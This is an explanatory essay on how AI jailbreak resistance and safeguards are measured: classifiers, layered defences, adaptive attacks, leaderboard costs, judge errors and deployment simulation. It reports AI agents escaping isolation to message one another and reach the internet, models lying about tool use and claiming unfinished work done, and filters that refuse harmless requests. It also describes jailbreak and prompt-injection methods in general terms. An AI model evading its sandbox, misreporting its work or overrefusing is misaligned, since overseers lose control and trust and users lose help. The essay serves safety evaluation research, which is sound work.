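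Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The paid testers found none against the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak against the last system may therefore also depend on who was attacking it.

Getting past the classifiers can make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The wide gap suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

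### Learning between attacks

Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the 2025 demonstration. In normal service, it would still have to deploy them before attackers responded, but it could then look for users who repeatedly set them off, investigate those users and update the classifiers after each attack it noticed.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads to a ban with probability $d$. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is

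$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

If $p$ is 1% and $d$ is 5%, an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, whereas an unmonitored attacker could keep trying until something worked. But someone who can open new accounts will need only about six on average, so a ban does little if accounts are easy to get. Patching can do more, because if the developer works out how the attack works and retrains the classifier to catch it, $p$ falls for everyone, including people with new accounts.

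However, the developer can learn only from attacks it notices. Attackers can practise on other models first and send the target only their best attempts. A patch may also come too late if one answer is enough to cause harm. Monitoring works best against people who need many attempts or a lot of help.

An attacker banned by one company can also move to another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race, in which the attacker may give up or be noticed by security staff before finding a model they can jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks would cost $24.

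OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out layered safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for unusual behaviour. During development, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on training, classifiers and investigating misuse.

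In those investigations, AI agents and people look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or attempts to copy the model. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter reading one conversation can't do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who get round its safeguards may lose access. OpenAI also reserves some capabilities for vetted users, through a programme for cyber defenders called Daybreak and a life-sciences model called Rosalind. Vetting helps when the danger of a request depends on who is asking, because it gives the company information about the user that isn't in the request.

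### When layers fail together

OpenAI intends each layer to prevent harm, reduce it or raise an alarm when another layer fails. The layers give less protection if they tend to fail on the same attacks.

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss an attack with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that defeats every layer. For each layer still to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. If failures on those are independent, the chance that an attack gets through is

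$$0.05+0.95\times 0.053^3\approx 0.05$$

This is 50 times as high, although no single layer has become worse. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help. The 5% is an average over attacks, and an attacker who discovers the disguise can use it every time.

In OpenAI's July 2026 breach, one shared component undermined two separate barriers. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they used an internal service for fetching software components to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

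The layers worked better together in September. An agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. OpenAI has since described a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt instruction. It also tests its isolated environments by having teams of its own models try to escape them, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company did not claim they were impossible to breach.

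Cunningham and colleagues compared how their detectors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The rankings from two classifiers built from language models agreed more closely than those from the probe and one of the classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. All three detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so the benefit probably came from the probe working differently. The researchers tuned the detectors' weights on the test exchanges, which may have inflated the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

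Attackers may be able to defeat layered safeguards one at a time if they can tell which layer blocked an attempt. If three independent layers each let through one attempt in ten, such an attacker might need only about 30 tries instead of 1,000, provided the tricks that beat each layer can be combined. Developers can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the attempt.

Extra layers can also block more of ordinary users' harmless messages. Three filters that each block 0.1% of harmless messages could together block up to 0.3%, unless the developer uses some of them only to flag messages for closer review.

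### Models that anyone can download

All these safeguards depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers or the probe. The developer can't ban that person, monitor their use or force a patch on their copy.

A downloaded model keeps its safety training, but the user can train it further. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could make an open DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests. The same weakness affected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could fine-tune through the companies' services. Those companies can inspect the training data or withdraw the service, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do either once someone has a copy.

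Users may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried three kinds of jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that had refused all their direct requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One attack, a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, needed no changes and took about 15 minutes to apply. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike Claude under the attacks that evaded Anthropic's classifiers.

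Struppek and colleagues ran these tests through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still add classifiers and monitor accounts. Other companies that host the model could do the same. These safeguards would not affect someone running a private copy, so the developer's last chance to restrict that person's use is before it releases the weights.

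## How should resistance to attack be measured?

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer needs to know how hard the model is to jailbreak. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a forbidden answer. This rate depends on the model, but also on which behaviours the testers ask for, how many attempts they allow, which attack they use and how they judge the answers. With Llama models, sampling many answers to each request raised the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from 1.6% to 74%, and the choice of judge alone could change a success rate fourfold.

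### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) finds that studies of jailbreaks often compare success rates that measure different things. It asks whether a new jailbreak that works on a chatbot 65% of the time is better than an older one that works 40% of the time, and likens this to a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Doctors use the survival rates of patients in the trial to estimate what will happen to other patients. In medicine, nobody would compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

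They ask researchers to specify what a success rate is supposed to estimate. This requires a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of forbidden requests, a rule for what counts as a bad answer, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's knowledge and resources. Let $p(P)$ be the probability that one attempt at request $P$ gets a bad answer under those conditions. The success rate for one attempt per request then estimates

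$$\alpha_1=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,p(P)\,]$$

while the rate for $k$ independent attempts, any of which may succeed, estimates

$$\alpha_k=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,1-(1-p(P))^k\,\right]$$

The success rate with one attempt per request and the success rate with several can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose each attempt with attack A has an independent 30% chance of working on any request, while attack B always works on 40% of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, B succeeds on 40% of requests and A on 30%. With ten attempts, A's expected success rate rises to 97%, while B's stays at 40%.

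A model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, can also affect how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to a model at different temperatures. With no randomness, a prompt either always works or always fails, so repeating it is pointless. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed until the highest settings, but individual prompts' chances of success became much more spread out between 0 and 1. Repeating prompts then helps an attacker more, which a test with one attempt per prompt would miss.

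A comparison also needs a sensible definition of failure. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a tester could define an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure this perfectly without learning anything about safety.

A benchmark's overall score can mix up how well a model keeps to its rules under attack with which rules its developer chose. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that count copying copyrighted text as a failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so the models do it when anyone asks.

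Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to measure each type of harm separately, use open models so that others can repeat the tests, and share standard benchmarks. They are worried because most defences proposed for image classifiers later proved flawed, often against attacks that already existed when the defences came out. This happened even though researchers had standard datasets and an obvious definition of error, both of which are harder to get for chatbots.

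They also point out that an old check for faulty tests doesn't work well for chatbots. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier by swapping in a different image, so if a defence survives that attack, something is wrong with the test. Against a chatbot, automated attacks may fail even with no limits on what they can write, while a person succeeds. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

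Simple objectives are easy to measure but may have little to do with harm. Kim and colleagues' ban on the word "purple" is as arbitrary as "hibiscus", but it was a useful test because the defences failed. If training can't enforce a ban on one word against a determined attacker, there is little reason to trust it to enforce a vaguer rule about weapons. If the defences had succeeded, we would have learned much less about whether training could enforce the weapons rule.

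### Counting the judge's mistakes

Most tests use a language model to decide which attacks succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers used five methods to attack four open models, asking for 100 forbidden behaviours. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with ratings of 3 or higher counting as harmful. Four judges from earlier research then scored the same answers.

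On a sample split equally between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because for some behaviours they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

The study's title overstates the problem. People rated only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because most attacks end in an obvious refusal and rating all of those would have cost too much. The sample therefore left out the easy cases. The judges were close to guessing on a narrower task, telling real successes from plausible false alarms. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the initial judge missed.

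False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. A model that never gives a harmful answer will seem to fail on 2% of requests after one attempt and, if the errors are independent, on 87% after 100. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and picks the answer most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

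A more demanding judge can do better. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of a checklist of harmful details. They compared this automated judge with people's labels for 600 answers. The two agreed on 89%. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If $a$ is the true success rate and those error rates hold, the measured rate will be

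$$m=0.764\,a+0.023\,(1-a)$$

The judge would measure a true attack success rate of 50% as 39%, and a true rate of zero as 2.3%. These errors make weak models look more resistant than they are and very strong ones slightly less resistant. In a random sample of 100 answers from GPT-5.5, the judge flagged two as successful attacks, and both were false alarms.

The leaderboard mostly avoids false alarms by counting universal jailbreaks, which have to work on at least 75% of the requests in a field. Scattered errors are very unlikely to reach that threshold. Missed successes are a bigger problem, because if the judge's errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count.

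In biology the judge missed 20 of 60 successful attacks. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. This may help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four main models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the expert-guided search found ten against the older Grok 4.3. The error rate is also only a rough estimate, since it comes from a sample of 60. Still, the random search's failure to find a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety in biology than it appears.

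Neither study established whether the harmful instructions would work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted compliance even if the content was wrong, and Timm and colleagues required specific, usable detail but didn't check its accuracy.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Even with a perfect judge, a test is misleading if the attack is too weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually against a fixed collection of attacks or a general-purpose attack program with a small budget.

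For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, human attackers, and a search in which a language model repeatedly improved its most promising attempts. Each method used the results of earlier attempts against the defended system to improve later ones. They also checked the successes by hand because one of their attack programs had earned high scores by exploiting the scoring method.

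The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, they succeeded 96% of the time, compared with a reported 2% for a fixed set of attacks. They succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a training method that makes a model produce nonsense instead of harmful content.

Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the other defences with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email to do office tasks while reading material that may contain a prompt injection. The table shows their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of attempts is the median for cases where the search succeeded within its limit of 800.

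| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Attempts needed | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
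| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares the actions) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON had perfect scores against the fixed attack, but the adaptive search showed that PIGuard's protection is only partial. It blocked 29% of the attacks and made the others take more attempts, but it also nearly halved the agent's usefulness score. Spotlighting did not reduce usefulness, but it barely hindered the attacker.

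The results for GPT-5 Mini are an even stronger argument against fixed tests. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even without a defence, so any defence tested this way would have seemed to work. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. On the open model Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without details of how MELON worked and 95% of the time with them. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know a defence's design, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the design leaks.

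The researchers also held a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. Among participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

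The contest also shows that a success rate per attempt can be misleading. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions got past Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% got past it with the PromptGuard filter added. The filter probably did not make attacks more than twice as easy. Contestants differed in skill, and some sent many poor attempts, so the rate depends heavily on who took part and how often they submitted.

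Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, which they tested on different tasks. They also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material, because a prompt injection can't change the plan, so most of the chosen attacks would have been bound to fail. Their results show that a low success rate against old attacks is poor evidence for a new defence, but not that every possible defence fails.

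### What success costs the attacker

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what it would cost. They don't consider a defence secure if someone can break it by running a cluster of processors for a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. This aim suits crimes such as fraud, where an attack has to pay for itself. It is less reassuring when the attacker wants a weapon capable of mass killing and may spend almost anything to get it.

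Their risk-compute curve plots the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent on each request. If $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $s_t$ is the share of attacks that haven't yet succeeded when step $t$ begins, allowing up to $\lambda$ steps costs an average of

$$\bar{C}(\lambda)=c_1s_1+c_2s_2+\dots+c_\lambda s_\lambda$$

An attack stops adding to the compute once it succeeds. The compute to 50% risk is the value of $\bar{C}$ at the first tested number of steps where at least half the attacks have succeeded. A steep curve means that a small amount of compute raises the attacker's success rate a lot. If the curve flattens out below 50%, running the same attack for more steps probably won't help much.

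The researchers attacked each model with three methods, using 200 forbidden behaviours and up to ten steps. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of arithmetic operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Model | Gradient search | Refinement by an attacker model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
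| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest increased the effort needed for gradient search 20-fold ($399.7/20.0$), but the effort needed for template attacks only 2.8-fold ($22.8/8.2$). Security depends on the successful attack that requires the least effort, so the 20-fold increase offers little protection against an attacker who can use templates instead.

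Much of the 20-fold increase also comes from how the researchers measure compute. Each step of gradient search runs the target model about 130 times, so its compute rises almost in proportion to the model's size, which grew about 15-fold. Only the remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from needing more steps. A template attack's compute rises less with the target's size because each step runs the target only once and the total includes a fixed-size judge. Gradient search's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, which is better evidence that the larger model resisted this attack.

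The attacks also required little compute in absolute terms. Gradient search took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for all 200 behaviours, or at most about three minutes for each. The compute an attack requires can increase 20-fold and still be small.

The extra safety training for Qwen3 had mixed results. Template and refinement attacks took somewhat more effort, but gradient search reached 50% success, which it had never done against the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like the strings that gradient search produces. The effort required for template attacks on the retrained model also differed about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment among the hardest to obtain and cybercrime among the easiest.

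Resistance also depends on the stage of training. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released versions from several stages. Template attacks needed 52.4 trillion operations to reach 50% risk after the model had learned from example answers, 40.9 trillion after training on people's preferences, and 25.7 trillion after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only an earlier version would overestimate the resistance of the finished model.

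An attacker can sometimes save money by preparing the attack on a cheaper model. When strings made with gradient search on the smallest Qwen2.5 model were used against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their success rate levelled off at 15% of behaviours. All these results come from small open models and attacks that didn't adapt to a defence, so they are more useful for deciding how to measure cost than for estimating the cost of attacking a leading commercial system.

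Counting arithmetic operations also leaves out human work. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports difficulty in time instead. Jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. An average across all content would have hidden how much better the biological safeguards were.

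### The leaderboards of 2026

FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack in dollars. Its testers ran the attacks through the developers' paid services in the weeks beginning June 29 and July 13, 2026. They built the attacks from 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Each attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a field, then on half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The attacker could send scripted follow-up messages but could not change the attack in response to the model's answers.

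The best-known figure, $58 for Grok 4.5, is the total cost of the random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every field. But under the technical report's rules, a jailbreak only has to be universal in one field to count, and the testers found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

An average per jailbreak also isn't what a new attacker should expect to pay, since the attacker needs only one and has to make sure that it works. For that reason, Timm and colleagues also estimate

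$$\text{cost}\approx\text{price per attempt}\times\text{attempts per candidate}\times\text{candidates tried}$$

The estimate of how hard a model is to jailbreak is raised when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find one when they all use the same idea than when they use many different ideas.

One experiment produced three cost figures for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. The average per jailbreak was $24. The estimated cost was $206 for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and fully tests only the promising ones, and $954 for one who fully tests every candidate. The ranking of the models is more stable than the prices. Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest under every setting the researchers tried. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they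 could not calculate a price for either.

FAR.AI reports a minimum of about $14,200 for those two models. The researchers are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak by the same method would cost at least that much, if one exists among the kinds of attack tested. Another method might cost less. Grok and Gemini have the same minimum in biology, so the leaderboard can't distinguish between any of the four models in that area.

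Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. It covers 54 models, and its attacks come from public contests. In early December 2026 its newest results were:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In a separate public contest with 24 models from November 16 to 27, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contestants can adapt their attacks to the model they are testing, but those attacks may be out of date when Gray Swan reuses them on a later model. Results from live contests and from reused attacks therefore aren't directly comparable.

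Gray Swan's percentages cannot be converted into FAR.AI's dollars either. Suppose that one attack in a thousand works on every request to a model and the others never work. The success rate per attempt is only 0.1%, but anyone who learns of the working attack can get every answer. A second model, on which every attack works 5% of the time, has a higher success rate per attempt but no universal jailbreak. The second model would rank as safer than the first on FAR.AI's measure but less safe on Gray Swan's.

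Neither measure penalizes a model for refusing harmless requests. Nasr and colleagues found that some filters reduced usefulness, so a leaderboard also needs to report how many harmless requests a model answers.

A robustness figure means little without its threat model and budget. "Grok 4.5 costs $24 to jailbreak" omits nearly everything that determined the price. A fuller version would be that in July 2026, an attacker who had FAR.AI's software but could not adapt could expect to spend about $206 to find one method that gets the model to answer three quarters of a set of requests about cyberattacks. Readers can then judge whether the figure applies to the attacker they are worried about.

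## How often will a model fail in ordinary use?

A developer can't estimate how often a model will fail people who aren't attacking it from how hard it is to jailbreak. Before release, there is also no record of ordinary use to sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces deployment simulation, which gets around this by replaying conversations that people had with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how well the method worked.

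### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message and remove identifying details.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each known kind, the researchers fix the instructions for an automated grader. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
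5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

If $D_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of conversations with the old model and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$ is the new model's expected harm on input $x$, the forecast estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\,[\,h_{\text{new}}(x)\,]$$

The developer wants the same average over $D_{\text{new}}$, the conversations people will have with the new model. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on how closely the two distributions match.

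Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

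The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate speech, encouraging emotional dependence and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after it. They fixed the revised forecasts before looking at the outcomes, so the test was blind, but these forecasts were not strictly made before release.

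### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Each method predicted whether nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common with each of three releases, making 27 predictions in all. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the adversarially chosen prompts seven times.

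Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. The prompts had drawn no extremist content from any model, so they couldn't show a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times, little better than chance.

The simulation also forecasts the rate itself, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of just under 0.9 for the simulation and almost the same for assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

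The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast a large rise in lying about tools, which someone relying on the previous rate would have missed. But over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it was no better than assuming unchanged rates. It came closer on 11, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$ in a test of whether it was better).

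The simulation came closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues emphasise this result because large changes matter most to a developer. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed.

The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the simulator, so that any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulator and the real service, such as how tools responded. These differences caused most of the largest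 errors. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers suspect was the main fault, and it still uses the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating how OpenAI staff use Codex, its coding agent.

Calculator hacking was also the audit's only real test. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it if OpenAI had run the audit before release. No other new kind of misbehaviour appeared in the period, so the audit's record consists of one fairly common example.

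The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and excludes temporary chats, business accounts, programs that call the model directly, and conversations with attached files. Someone planning to misuse a model can easily choose a temporary chat or refuse to share data, so the sample may contain a smaller share of attackers than the full traffic.

Outside researchers don't have even this sample, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Simulations based on WildChat predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to settle a close comparison.

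OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If 700 million people each sent one message a week, a failure at that rate would happen 3,500 times a week. The method is likely to miss rarer failures altogether. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI therefore still considers red teaming and other stress tests necessary for rare, severe failures.

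### What a clean test proves

When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If each of $n$ independent prompts has probability $p$ of causing a failure, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a test with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. Even a million replies without a failure would be compatible with a rate of three per million, or about 2,100 failures a week among those 700 million users.

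The rule gives an upper limit, but not how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures that with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. With failure rates of $p_u$ for the unsafe model and $p_s$ for the acceptable one, a clean result on $n$ prompts gives

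$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda$ gives the new odds. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail 0.1% or 0.05% of the time. After 520 prompts with no failures, $\Lambda$ is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda$ is 0.073 and the probability of the higher rate falls to 7%, so the same test result is much stronger evidence against the higher rate.

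The table compares each failure rate with one half as high.

| Higher failure rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 prompts | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

The factor depends on which two failure rates are compared, but a small test is still weak evidence even when the alternative to a 0.1% rate is a model that never fails. In that case, 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds of the 0.1% rate by 0.59.

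A single failure can be evidence for either a lower or a higher failure rate, depending on which rates are compared. One failure in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. The same result favours 0.1% over 0.05%, but only by a factor of 1.54. By contrast, one verified example is enough to show that a model can produce a certain weapon design, though no number of refusals can prove that it can't.

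How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should ask for a factor of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

These calculations assume independent prompts, but test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 versions and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts.

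A clean test, like a red team's results, is evidence only about the kinds of prompt it contains. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is a reason not to use the test sets to estimate failures in ordinary use, but it doesn't make them worse as attacks, since real attackers may write similar prompts.

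A good red team can get more evidence from fewer trials than a fixed test set. Suppose a team's full campaign of attacks breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In the comparison between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires the team's success rate on acceptable models as well as on unsafe ones.

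Kaur made up these percentages as an illustration. To measure the first, a red team would have to practise on models known to be unsafe, and few developers report doing so. When an expert adapts each message to the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. Counting the messages separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

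Some prompts that got a safe answer in a test may have come close to getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues use this information in their forecasts by extending a curve from the ten riskiest prompts in a test to a much larger set.

Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of failure that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large $n$

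$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-b}$$

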